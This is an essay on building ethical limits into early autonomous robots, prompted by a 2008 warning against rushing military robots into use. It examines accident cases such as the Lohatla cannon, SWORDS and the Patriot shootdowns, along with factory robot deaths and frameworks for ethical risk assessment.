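# Building ethical limits into early autonomous robots, and the risk of releasing them too soon

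## The 2008 warning and the terms it uses

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out without a person steering. Hospitals use these robots to carry linen and medicine, armies use them to find bombs, and some cities have driverless taxis. Because nobody approves each movement, designers have to build any moral or legal limits into the robot before it is used. The field of robot ethics studies how to do this, and the US military paid for some of its early research.

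In December 2008, three researchers at California Polytechnic State University finished one such study, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), for the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy. They wanted to guide work on armed robots, not stop it. They asked only for a robot that breaks the laws of war less often than human soldiers do, and left aside whether anyone could build a perfectly ethical one. They were surprised that the Defense Department's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 never used the word "ethics".

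Their short warning about haste appears in a list of seven forces that drive military robotics. Congress had set deadlines for replacing crewed aircraft and vehicles, which put developers under growing pressure to build and deploy robots. They write that a "rush to market" makes inadequate design or programming more likely. Without a sustained effort to build in ethical controls, they see "little hope" that the early generations of autonomous robots will be adequate, and the robots' mistakes may lead to deaths. *Robots in War*, a book chapter by Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), repeats the argument almost word for word.

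The warning contains two claims, one about speed and one about neglect, and one can be true without the other. A developer who has ten years but never thinks about ethics will still release a machine without ethical controls. The authors presumably think that haste leads to neglect, because teams tend to drop work on ethics when a deadline is near, but they do not argue for this. They also cite no evidence in the passage that haste makes robot software worse. A page later they list military accidents, including one in 2007 in which a robotic cannon killed nine South African soldiers, but they do not trace any of them to a deadline.

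### The deadlines from Congress

Lin and colleagues' word "market" is slightly odd, since the pressure they describe in this passage came from a legislature. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress called for one third of operational deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far inside enemy territory, to be unmanned by 2010, and one third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues call these "mandates". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012), a briefing for members of Congress, uses the softer word "goal" for the aircraft target, and the difference bears on how much pressure the deadlines could have created. The Defense Department's definition of an unmanned aircraft includes those flown by a pilot on the ground, so the Air Force and Navy could in principle have met their target with remote control alone, without any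 autonomous machine judgement.

The military missed both targets. The evidence for ground vehicles is direct. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, said the Army would fall well short of the target, which was "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and technically difficult. The news site FedScoop later listed it among the military's missed modernisation goals. In 2018, three years after the deadline, Army Secretary Mark Esper still only hoped to begin fielding autonomous or semi-autonomous fighting vehicles within ten years, according to Nextgov's *Army secretary wants robot vehicles on the battlefield by 2028*.

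The United States had no unmanned deep-strike aircraft when Congress set the goal, and the joint programme to develop one ended in 2006. At the start of 2012 the Congressional Research Service counted more than 7,400 unmanned aircraft in the military, most of them small enough for a soldier to launch by hand. The only purpose-built combat aircraft among them appear to be two Navy demonstrators. Predators and Reapers carried missiles, but the same analysts regard them as reconnaissance designs with weapons added. *Innovation Lost*, a National Defense University paper by Turner and Wickert, dates the Navy demonstrator's first flight to 2011, a year after the deadline. A strike aircraft was meant to follow, but the Pentagon replaced it with a refuelling tanker in 2016.

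As far as the record shows, the services missed these deadlines rather than fill the quota with half-finished machines. This doesn't support the warning, but it doesn't refute it either, because a deadline that people feel free to miss puts little pressure on them.

A stronger push came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to the Congressional Research Service, urgent-needs funding let commanders obtain new drones without the usual lengthy procurement. Some models skipped the competitions in which the military might have tested them against one another and went directly to the field, where troops experimented with them. "Release pressure" means deadlines, competition or funding needs that reward putting a robot into use sooner, and urgent, funded demand from soldiers surely counts too.

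### Robot, autonomy and ethical control

Lin and colleagues define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where "thinks" means that it deliberates in some way rather than just reacting mechanically. A robot does not have to travel, so a sentry gun fixed to the ground counts if its turret can swivel. A child's remote-controlled car is not a robot, because the child makes every decision. A Predator drone counts to the extent that it handles some decisions, such as navigation, by itself.

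They define autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, once someone has activated the machine and "at least in some areas of operation". The last qualification means that a machine can be autonomous in one function and not in another. SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle that the Army armed with a machine gun, could find its own way to a target by satellite positioning, but a soldier at a safe distance fired the gun. The definition deliberately leaves out free will and moral responsibility, so calling a robot autonomous does not imply that anyone could sensibly blame it.

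Their list of definitions omits "ethical controls", the central term in the warning. A workable definition is any part of a robot's design that keeps its actions within moral or legal limits that someone has chosen. Examples include a rule in the software, a weapon that cannot fire until a person turns a key, and a map of places the robot may not enter.

Ordinary safety engineering overlaps with this but usually requires less. Suppose a robot is carrying linen along a hospital corridor at night and a patient has collapsed in its path. The scanner registers an obstacle, and the robot slows down, steers around the patient and delivers the linen on time. An engineer checking for collisions would pass it, because no component failed and the robot touched nobody. Most people would still say it should have stopped and called a nurse. To do that, it would need two things its collision system does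 not provide: a way to tell a person in trouble from a box on the floor, and an instruction that the person comes before the linen.

The line between safety and ethics is not sharp, since requiring a robot to stop before it hits a person is also a moral limit. Lin and colleagues argue that once a robot must choose among different courses of action, a concern for safety becomes a need for some capacity to make moral judgements.

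### How much of the judgement sits in the machine

They take their main distinction from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, whose book *Moral Machines* came out in the same year. A robot is operationally moral when its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and programmed a suitable response to each. Its makers and the people who deploy it have already weighed the consequences and decided which rule applies. A robot is functionally moral when it can assess moral considerations itself and respond to them. The linen robot is operationally moral if it sounds an alarm whenever it detects a human shape on the floor. If it is carrying blood to an operating theatre and must decide whether to wait with the patient or go on, and nobody has programmed an answer, it needs something closer to functional morality.

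Lin and colleagues doubt that operational morality will be enough for many robots. They argue that increasingly autonomous machines will meet influences their designers did not anticipate, either because the surroundings are complex or because people use the machines in ways nobody planned. Engineers also cannot predict how a complicated system will behave when it receives new inputs.

All of these reasons weaken as the robot's operating domain shrinks. This domain is the set of places, tasks and conditions that its makers design it for and allow it to work in. The authors themselves think that for a robot that only patrols a border, or only uses force in a carefully bounded area, it is enough at first to program in the basic rules that apply there. An early robot may therefore need only operational morality, provided that someone actually keeps it inside its domain.

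The philosopher James Moor had proposed a finer scale in 2006, with four kinds of ethical agent:

- An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose use has moral consequences, whatever its makers intended. Moor's example was the robot jockey that replaced young boys in Qatar's camel races.
- An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because its designers built the constraint in, as with a cash machine that pays out the right sum. It has no representation of right and wrong.
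- An *explicit ethical agent* does represent ethical categories and reasons with them.
- A *full ethical agent* makes moral judgements as an adult human being does, with consciousness, intentions and free will.

The linen robot that drives around the patient is, in this respect, only an ethical-impact agent. Adding the alarm makes it an implicit ethical agent, which is roughly what Wallach and Allen mean by operational morality. Functional morality covers the range from there to explicit ethical agents. The 2008 warning does not require a full ethical agent, because a machine can keep to a limit without understanding the reason for it.

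### Rules, learning, or both

Engineers who want to give a robot some moral capacity can work top-down or bottom-up. In a top-down approach, they take an ethical theory or a set of rules, work out what a computer would need to apply it, and write the algorithms. In a bottom-up approach, they create an environment that rewards the robot for praiseworthy actions as it tries different ones, so that it learns its standards from experience.

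The familiar objection to rules is that they conflict, and Isaac Asimov built many of his science-fiction stories on such conflicts. His three laws forbid a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; require it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and require it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. This ranking cannot settle a conflict within a single law, such as when two people give contradictory orders or when protecting one person would harm another. Read strictly, the inaction clause would also keep a robot so busy with small risks to bystanders that it never did its work. Asimov tried removing the clause, but Lin and colleagues point out that a robot could then start an automatic firing sequence, see a civilian wander into the line of fire and let the sequence continue without breaking any law.

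Replacing the list of rules with a single principle, such as doing the greatest good for the greatest number, removes conflicts between rules but requires a lot of computation. The robot would have to forecast how each option would affect everyone concerned, and it might not finish before it had to act. With either approach, the robot also has to understand the situation in front of it. A robot ordered to prevent harm must recognise that a surgeon bending over a wounded soldier with a knife is not attacking him, and the rule does not contain the knowledge needed to tell the difference.

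Learning avoids some of this rigidity but has its own problems. Someone must still define good conduct before the robot can be rewarded for it. Bottom-up methods work best with one clear goal, but moral situations tend to involve several. In a new situation, the robot can rely only on what it has learned, and a trained network produces no explanation of its actions.

Lin and colleagues therefore prefer a hybrid that combines learning with some top-down rules. They argue partly by analogy with people, who add upbringing, experience and explicit principles to their inherited dispositions. They also argue that learned habits can adapt to circumstances the programmers never imagined, while the principles provide a way to evaluate a proposed action and explain it afterwards.

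The analogy is suggestive at best, since many people with the same mixture behave badly, as the authors' own figures on soldiers' conduct in Iraq show. The division of labour works only if the two parts fail on different occasions. If the learned part of the linen robot mistakes the patient for a heap of laundry, the rule about patients is never applied. The authors had no working hybrid to cite, and they concede that engineers must cross many technological thresholds before one becomes a serious possibility.

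Their advice for the near term is much closer to top-down. They recommend programming the robot with the laws of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when soldiers may use force), having it obey them steadfastly, and making sure it enters only situations it can handle. This seems the sounder proposal for an early robot. However, it suits an army better than a maker of hospital or household robots, because the manufacturer has no written code for the job as complete as the army's.

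### What developers cannot know in advance

Whichever approach they choose, developers cannot foresee everything a robot will do. Lin and colleagues reject as outdated the belief that robots will do only what people have programmed them to do. Teams now write programs with millions of lines of code, and no team member knows the whole program. Lin and colleagues conclude that no individual can predict the effect of a given command "with absolute certainty", since parts of a large program may interact in untested ways. They add that if engineers could predict what a learning robot would learn, they would program it that way from the start.

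The point about large programs is hard to dispute but weaker than it may sound, because it concerns what a single person can know for certain. A team with good tools may know much more than any one member. The argument about learning is less convincing. Engineers sometimes train a system because writing the same behaviour by hand would take too long, not because they have no idea what the system will do. More importantly, an ethical control requires confidence that the robot will not do certain things, and that is sometimes possible without predicting exactly what it will do. For example, a speed limiter keeps a vehicle below walking pace whatever route its software picks.

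In a parenthesis to the warning, the authors describe the "first-generation" problem: people will not know exactly which errors and mistaken harms autonomous robots will commit until the robots have committed them. The word "exactly" makes this a modest claim, and probably a true one, because developers can find many errors beforehand but can complete the list only after the robot has been among people. Without that word, the claim would imply that testing is pointless, which the authors do not believe, since they want testing against external criteria to decide whether a robot's moral programming works.

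Drones offer a partial parallel. Figures collected by the Congressional Research Service show that in 2005 the Predator had 20 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, against about 4 for the F-16 fighter. By 2009 the Air Force put the Predator's rate at 7.5. This drop is consistent with the Air Force having learned from its losses, but it is little evidence about moral mistakes by machines, because pilots flew these aircraft remotely and investigators blamed human error for most drone accidents.

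Even a patient developer faces the first-generation problem. More time before release helps catch errors that testing can reveal, and a hurried team will presumably miss more of them. But extra time does much less about errors that appear only when a robot is used around the public. For those errors, the main concern is how many people the robot can hurt before somebody notices and stops it.

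## Who has been hurt by early robots, and why

If some errors appear only once a robot is among people, past accidents are among the best guides a developer has. The remedy depends on the cause. If the program was wrong, someone has to rewrite it. If the robot failed to detect a person or mistook one thing for another, it needs better sensors or more cautious behavior when its readings are uncertain. A worn gear calls for a stronger part and regular inspection, and an operator's mistake may call for training or a clearer screen. If the layout of a workplace lets people stand within reach of a moving arm, a fence may do more good than any change to the software.

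Serious accidents usually have several causes, so giving each case a single label can mislead. It is more useful to list the causes investigators found and then ask whether a different program would have prevented the harm. Lin and colleagues did not do this for the two military cases they cited in 2008, and both are weak evidence for a warning about programming.

### The South African cannon

On 12 October 2007, South African soldiers were spending their first day using live ammunition in an exercise at Lohatla, an army range in the Northern Cape. Eight anti-aircraft guns stood 20 metres apart in a line facing north, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Technicians had just repaired one of them, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon cannon. When it fired, the mount swung 90 degrees to the left, which would have pointed the barrels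 along the line of guns. Nine soldiers died, and 14 were wounded according to Lin and colleagues, or 15 according to the South African accounts. Press reports put the length of the burst at anywhere from an eighth of a second to two seconds, which was too short for anyone to intervene.

Software soon came under suspicion. Richard Young, who ran the defence technology company CCII, told the South African news site ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during earlier firing trials. The crew had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it from swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon warned against putting this model under fully automatic control. The guns were fitted with automatic controls anyway, and Oerlikon took no part in the work because of an arms embargo.

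The official inquiry blamed a mechanical fault instead. A board led by a retired general, with a technical committee of independent engineers and scientists, found a break between the gearbox that turns the gun and a selector lever for its hand drive. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the police also ruled out a software glitch. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

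The board's findings came out in January 2008, eleven months before Lin and colleagues finished their study. The study cites only a 2007 news story about the accident, in the same paragraph as a remark that computers are especially prone to bugs. Unless the board was wrong, the accident does not support a warning about programming. It is also poor evidence about early machines, since the army had commissioned the guns in 1991.

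The official findings should be treated with some caution, because the armed forces were investigating their own accident and the defence minister announced the results to the public. Young remained sure that somebody had been negligent. He believed the gun was missing its end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc and, by his account, would also have disconnected the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. If he was right, the case is relevant to ethical controls, because an end-stop is about the simplest one there is and keeps the barrels away from people whether the fault is in the gearbox or in the software.

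### SWORDS in Iraq

SWORDS, the US Army's small tracked vehicle with a machine gun, hurt nobody. The Army sent three to Iraq in the summer of 2007. The following April, The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robots had turned their guns on American soldiers almost at once. The story came from Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, but his quoted words were much milder: "The gun started moving when it was not intended to move."

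In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, a National Defense article, Magnuson reported that Fahey also said the turret had moved without a command, but the gun had never fired by itself. Even so, Fahey said, "everybody lost confidence in it". According to Gizmodo, the robot's maker, Foster-Miller, called the story of robots aiming at their own side "an urban legend" and insisted that SWORDS was still in the field. Lin and colleagues mention both versions and add that, according to the later reports, there were malfunctions during development and testing, before the robots went to Iraq. They conclude that the full story had probably not emerged.

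The accounts conflict less than they seem to. A Foster-Miller vice-president told Magnuson that the robots were in Iraq but were kept in fixed positions behind sandbags because senior officers thought it unsafe to let them patrol. Two years later, Shay (2010) wrote in *Pandora's Box*, a Naval War College paper, that the Army had never publicly said exactly what happened. The best she could find was a project official's statement that "some technical issues still remain" and that soldiers had not used the gun in combat.

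Nothing in these accounts suggests that a robot selected a soldier as a target. An operator aimed and fired the gun from a terminal, so a turret that turned without a command was a control failure, and the barrel might have pointed at anyone standing there. Bad software could cause this, but so could a loose wire, radio interference or a faulty motor.

SWORDS is better evidence about haste. The Army had developed it under an "urgent needs" request, the same kind of shortcut that brought new drones to the field, and Fahey said that this sped up the work but made the engineering less thorough. Fahey, an official responsible for the robot, thus supported the link between speed and poor design, for which Lin and colleagues had given no evidence. But this was one man's judgement after an embarrassing episode, there was no slower programme for comparison, and development had taken three years.

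But Fahey also feared that one really bad accident could keep armed robots out of service for 10 to 20 years. That fear may help explain why the Army kept the robot behind sandbags after hurrying it to Iraq.

### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot shootings of 2003 are much stronger evidence, because people died and the machine's own classification was part of the reason. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and launches missiles to intercept them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also examined a third incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

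The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, is the fullest public account. The British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait with two men aboard. As it began its descent, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of such missile around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them.

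Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that automatically answers an electronic query. The battery sent the query and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the transponder without warning in the cockpit. The battery's screen showed the aircraft as a missile coming directly at it. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

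The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the crew's equipment and training. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had no codes loaded for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had focused on recognising general threats and barely covered false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

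US Central Command officials instead attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two explanations are compatible, since a working transponder would have prevented the shooting and tighter criteria very probably would have too. The case therefore belongs under programming, perception, mechanical fault and human operation.

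The programming error was that people had chosen criteria that were wrong for the place. The British findings contain no evidence that the computer misapplied those criteria. A developer could check every line of such a program against its specification without finding the mistake.

The Defense Science Board described a wider mismatch between Patriot and the conditions in which it was used. The system was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software, which would make sense under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile. With that many flights, even a system that mistook only one in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real missiles.

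The Patriot missile system's safety record looks far worse per engagement than per flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report on the US Army's programme for fitting weapons to their operators, counts 11 engagements by American batteries. Two of them hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%, which is the figure that should matter to an officer deciding whether to trust the next alarm. A pilot would care more about the rate per flight, which was about one loss in 20,000 coalition flights.

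Hawley's most damaging finding is that the Army could have known that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, because operational tests had shown it. Developers did not fully fix the problem when they upgraded the software, and the crews' training did not cover it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had also encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question.

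The misclassification is better described as a result of neglect. It had appeared in tests before the war, so it was not an example of the first-generation problem, and it does not look like the result of a rush, because Patriot had been in service since the early 1980s. Patriot's history shows that neglect can last for decades without deadline pressure.

The role of the crews is harder to judge. Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) that a military investigation attributed the loss of the second aircraft, a Navy F/A-18, to the operators of two Patriot batteries. Yet the system had misclassified that aircraft too, as a ballistic missile. Hawley agrees that crews relied too heavily on the machine, but he warns against blaming them too much, because years earlier designers, trainers and commanders had made the decisions that led to this reliance.

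Both Hawley's laboratory and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over firing. This would help only if operators had the time and information to disagree with the computer, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either. The board cautioned that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes, and its full report is classified.

### Deaths and injuries at work

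Most of the recorded harm to civilians comes from factories. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. Layne searched the written descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. The search misses any death whose description lacks those words, and Layne thinks his total may be too low.

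An earlier count by his own agency, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That total is about 50% higher, even though the period is two years shorter. The difference presumably comes from different definitions of a robot death, which suggests how uncertain these figures are.

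In 32 of Layne's 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the person who died. It would be easy to read this as 32 failures of programming. The individual investigations that he describes, one of them from before his period, suggest otherwise:

- In 1984 a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the arm struck the worker.
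- An injection-moulding machine began its next cycle while somebody was on top of the robot looking for tools.
- A laser-guided forklift started up again and crushed a person who was trying to remove a piece of debris from it.

In all three cases the machine seems to have been doing its normal job, and nobody had properly cut the power and locked it off. At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. Where the records describe the task, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

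Most safety engineers would attribute such deaths to human operation or workplace design, and Layne's advice fits that view. He wants employers to keep people out of the robot's enclosure, and to shut off and lock the power before any non-routine job. But the deaths also show how little the robots could detect. In the first recorded robot death in the United States, an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant in 1979. The robot kept working, and 30 minutes passed before anyone found the body.

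This arm, like the hospital robot that steers around a collapsed patient, may have followed its program correctly and still lacked an ethical control. In 1979, a fence with a switch in the gate would have been a far more realistic control than a robot that could recognise people.

In South Korean figures, workers seem to bear more of the blame. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 and attributed 237 directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous area. It divides direct causes into unsafe behaviour and unsafe conditions, with no separate category for programming faults. The label "unsafe behaviour" can also leave out why a worker took the risk. Someone who reaches into a running machine to clear a jam may work for a supervisor who hates to see the line stop.

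Lee and colleagues look for deeper causes in the person, the job and the organisation, and conclude that risk assessments should pay more attention to the operator's personal traits. But in the assessments they studied, two of the three worksites had no barrier between the operator and a robot less than two metres away. Adding barriers seems a simpler measure to try first.

Less serious injuries are more varied, and many have nothing to do with how a robot behaves. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims in the state's insurance records for injured workers. About 85% involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. In 202 claims the robot had no power at the time, so its program can hardly have caused the injury. Some workers strained their backs lifting robot parts, and 114 claims came from falls,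 slips and trips.

Reviewers classed the robot as autonomous or automatic in only 34 of the Ohio claims. This does not show that autonomous robots are safe, since few of them may have been in use. The descriptions were one to three sentences long. In a third of the claims, reviewers could not tell whether the robot had power, and in more than half they could not tell whether it stood in a cage.

Perception matters more in the severe injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of reports to the federal workplace safety regulator, recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. A sensor that detects a whole person at the gate may miss a hand between two moving parts. The analysis singles out finger amputations as an injury to reduce and also recommends more detailed accident reports.

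None of these studies has a category for faulty programming, so they don't show what share of the harm it caused. The case descriptions give the impression that the share is small in factories, and that people mostly get hurt because they are within reach of a machine doing its ordinary work. But the descriptions may miss programming faults, because an investigator who finds an open gate and a moving arm already has an adequate explanation and may never look at the code.

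The totals also don't measure how dangerous robots are per hour of use. Layne found between seven and nine deaths in each period of five or six years, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If American factories followed a similar path, deaths per robot fell considerably. In Ohio, yearly claims fell by about half over two decades, and Suresh and colleagues think that new safety standards may have helped. But neither study measured how many hours people spent near robots, so it is hard to tell how much of any decline came from safer machines, fewer workers on the factory floor, or workers not filing claims for minor injuries such as bruises.

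### Operating theatres and public places

Layne's census covers people at work, so it leaves out patients. The cause of harm is even harder to establish for them, because they are usually ill or injured before the robot moves. A report filed after robotic surgery may show that a robot was used and that the patient was harmed, but not that the robot caused the harm. The patient may have died of the disease, or of bleeding that can happen with any technique. The mistake may have been the surgeon's, since common surgical robots follow the surgeon's hands and do not choose where to cut. Or an instrument may have broken inside the patient, which would be evidence that the robot was at fault.

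To tell these apart, an investigator needs the machine's log, an account of the operation and some idea of how similar patients fare without a robot. Counting reports does not solve the problem, because the count will rise as surgeons perform more robotic operations, even if each operation is as safe as before. It may also rise when publicity or a lawsuit prompts hospitals to report more, and it will be too low if staff regard a malfunction as a nuisance and carry on without reporting it.

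Robots in public places leave an even patchier record. A death at work normally leads to official paperwork, but a passer-by with a sore shin may tell nobody. When an incident does attract attention, often through a video, the most important fact is who or what was controlling the robot. Suppose a humanoid robot swings its leg at a public demonstration and hits a spectator:

- If the robot was choosing its own movements, it may have failed to detect the spectator, or its program may have given too little weight to keeping clear.
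- If a person was steering it remotely, the operator may have misjudged the distance, or the radio link may have lagged.
- If it was replaying a fixed routine, it may have performed every step correctly, and the mistake was to let a crowd stand within reach.

All three would look the same in a ten-second clip. People confused them when they retold the SWORDS story, describing a remotely operated gun with a faulty turret as a robot rebellion.

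Even a large collection of clips would not be a representative sample, because people share footage of a robot knocking somebody over and rarely share footage of uneventful use. Ten such clips could come from a hundred hours of use or from a million, and those two rates would justify opposite decisions about whether to keep selling the robot. A lack of clips is also weak evidence that a robot is safe, especially in private homes, where there may be nobody filming.

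Driverless cars have left better evidence. Investigators could reconstruct crashes such as Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023 in some detail, partly because the vehicles recorded what their sensors detected. Makers of humanoid robots could keep similar records of who was in control, what the robot detected and how many hours it had spent near people.

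## Deciding what the robot must and must not do

The Patriot computer that classified a British aircraft as a missile may have applied its criteria perfectly, but the criteria were wrong for Iraq. People choose such criteria before anyone writes a program, and they also decide who is responsible for the robot's conduct, which harms to look for, where the robot may work and which rules it must follow.

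### Who carries the duty

Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether ethical rules belong in a robot. Lin and colleagues think they do, because autonomous robots will make choices that can harm people. They prefer a machine with a limited ability to make moral decisions to an "ethically blind" one. If a hospital's linen robot finds a collapsed patient, for example, its response depends on what somebody has already built into it.

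The opposing view is that duties belong only to people. In September 2010 two British research councils brought together experts in technology, industry, law, the arts and social science to write rules for robotics. The result, EPSRC's *Principles of robotics*, rejects Asimov's laws mainly because they treat robots as if they were people, when the humans who design and use robots should be the subjects of any law. It has five principles:

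- Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
- Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
- Nobody should design a robot to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to find out that it is a machine.
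- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one Britain keeps for cars.

Some roboticists have rewritten Asimov's laws. Their first law forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the people and the machine together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their third lets a robot protect itself only if it can also hand over control smoothly.

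van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, go further and attack the reasons for building robots that reason morally without a person's input at the time. One of these reasons is that robots will inevitably work in hospitals and wars, where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that working in such a place does not give a robot a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs good training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only informs the operator, who still decides.

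Some critics of giving robots moral reasoning treat preventing harm as ordinary safety. A lift door has a sensor and a lawnmower has a guard, and neither needs moral reasoning. If a robot is too complex to predict, its owners can restrict where they use it. Nobody can predict the next move of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, for example, but it can only make moves on a board. The critics also worry that the word "moral" may lead users to believe that a robot cares about them. They want no further commercial development of robots with moral reasoning until advocates give better reasons for building them.

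Much of this is persuasive, but the examples are favourable to the argument. Corti works as an adviser because there is always an operator on the line. The linen robot may have nobody nearby, and the Patriot crew, though formally in charge, had about a minute to act and a misleading screen. UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), a white paper by British academics, applies Kant's principle that "ought implies can" to such cases. If a shipping company moves its captains ashore to watch several unmanned vessels at once, it should design the work so that one person can keep all of them safe, because otherwise captains will be blamed for accidents they had no means to prevent.

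The comparison with lift doors also omits the need to call for help. A linen robot that steers around the patient is as safe as a lift door, but it still needs an instruction to raise the alarm. Raising an alarm is not moral reasoning, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not object to it. EPSRC's second principle also allows it, since designers can comply with the law only by building some limits into the machine.

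A nurse who delegates lifting a patient to a robot still has a duty not to injure him, so she needs good reason to believe that the robot is designed not to injure him.

The disagreement is therefore only about whether a robot should ever weigh competing considerations for itself. Even Lin and colleagues do not want to hold the robot responsible. They blame the commanding officer who chose to deploy it, or the programmer or manufacturer if the officer could not have known of a fault. For an early robot, it seems sensible for people to keep the duty, settle the foreseeable conflicts in advance, and build the resulting limits into the machine. In a conflict that nobody foresaw, the robot can only fall back on a default, such as stopping and calling someone, and the default will sometimes be wrong.

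### Finding the ethical hazards

An ethical hazard is a possible source of moral harm, which includes deception and loss of privacy as well as physical injury. UK-RAS Network lists seven areas of concern: bias, deception, employment, opacity, safety, oversight and privacy. A crash test would not reveal some of these hazards. For example, a driverless car trained on pictures of mostly one ethnic group may be more likely to fail to recognise other people as human, and its record of journeys could help a stalker to follow its owner.

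Ethical risk assessment applies the methods of safety engineering to this longer list. The team records each hazard and the people it could affect, estimates how severe and how likely the harm is, changes the design and reassesses the remaining risk. UK-RAS Network cited the 2016 edition of BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, cite the 2023 edition. They also cite IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an international engineers' association, which offers a model process for addressing ethical concerns during design. They consider published principles of this kind necessary but too abstract for a developer to work out from them what one particular robot should do.

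A toy makes a good exercise, because it is unlikely to injure anyone. EPSRC's commentary on its fourth principle points out that once a user is attached to a robot toy, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs, and charge the family for them. Suppose a company plans a talking teddy bear for young children. It listens through a microphone, answers over the internet and stores what the child has told it. Part of an assessment might look like this:

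| Hazard | Change to the design | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The child becomes attached, and the bear asks for paid extras | Remove all requests for purchases | The child is still attached, and the company may close the service |
| The bear records family conversations | Delete recordings every night | Parents cannot check what the bear said |
| The child believes that the bear has feelings | Have it answer truthfully if the child asks | A small child may not ask, or may not believe the answer |
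| The child tells the bear that an adult is hurting them | Alert a parent | The parent may be the one doing it |

Deleting the recordings protects privacy but weakens oversight, so the team has to consider the hazards together. The last hazard is presumably the rarest and by far the worst, and a team that ranked hazards by frequency would reach it last. An engineer might never think of it, but a social worker would raise it at once, which is a good reason to invite people from outside the company.

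This reflection takes time, and UK-RAS Network notes that project pressures may crowd it out. It adds that, in at least one author's experience, design reviews rarely leave room for it. This is thin evidence, but it describes a plausible way for haste to lead to neglect, the link assumed in the 2008 warning.

### Deciding which risks are acceptable

No assessment removes every risk, so somebody has to decide which of the remaining ones to accept. Lin and colleagues offer five tests:

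- *Consent.* Do the people at risk accept it voluntarily? Passive smoking is more objectionable than smoking, even if the danger is smaller, because the passive smoker never agreed to it.
- *Informed consent.* Do they understand the nature of the risk?
- *Affected population.* Does the risk fall on people whose role is known to be dangerous, or on bystanders and the especially vulnerable?
- *Seriousness.* How bad would the harm be?
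- *Probability.* How likely is it? A ten-kilometre asteroid might wipe out humanity, but the chance of one hitting the Earth is reassuringly low.

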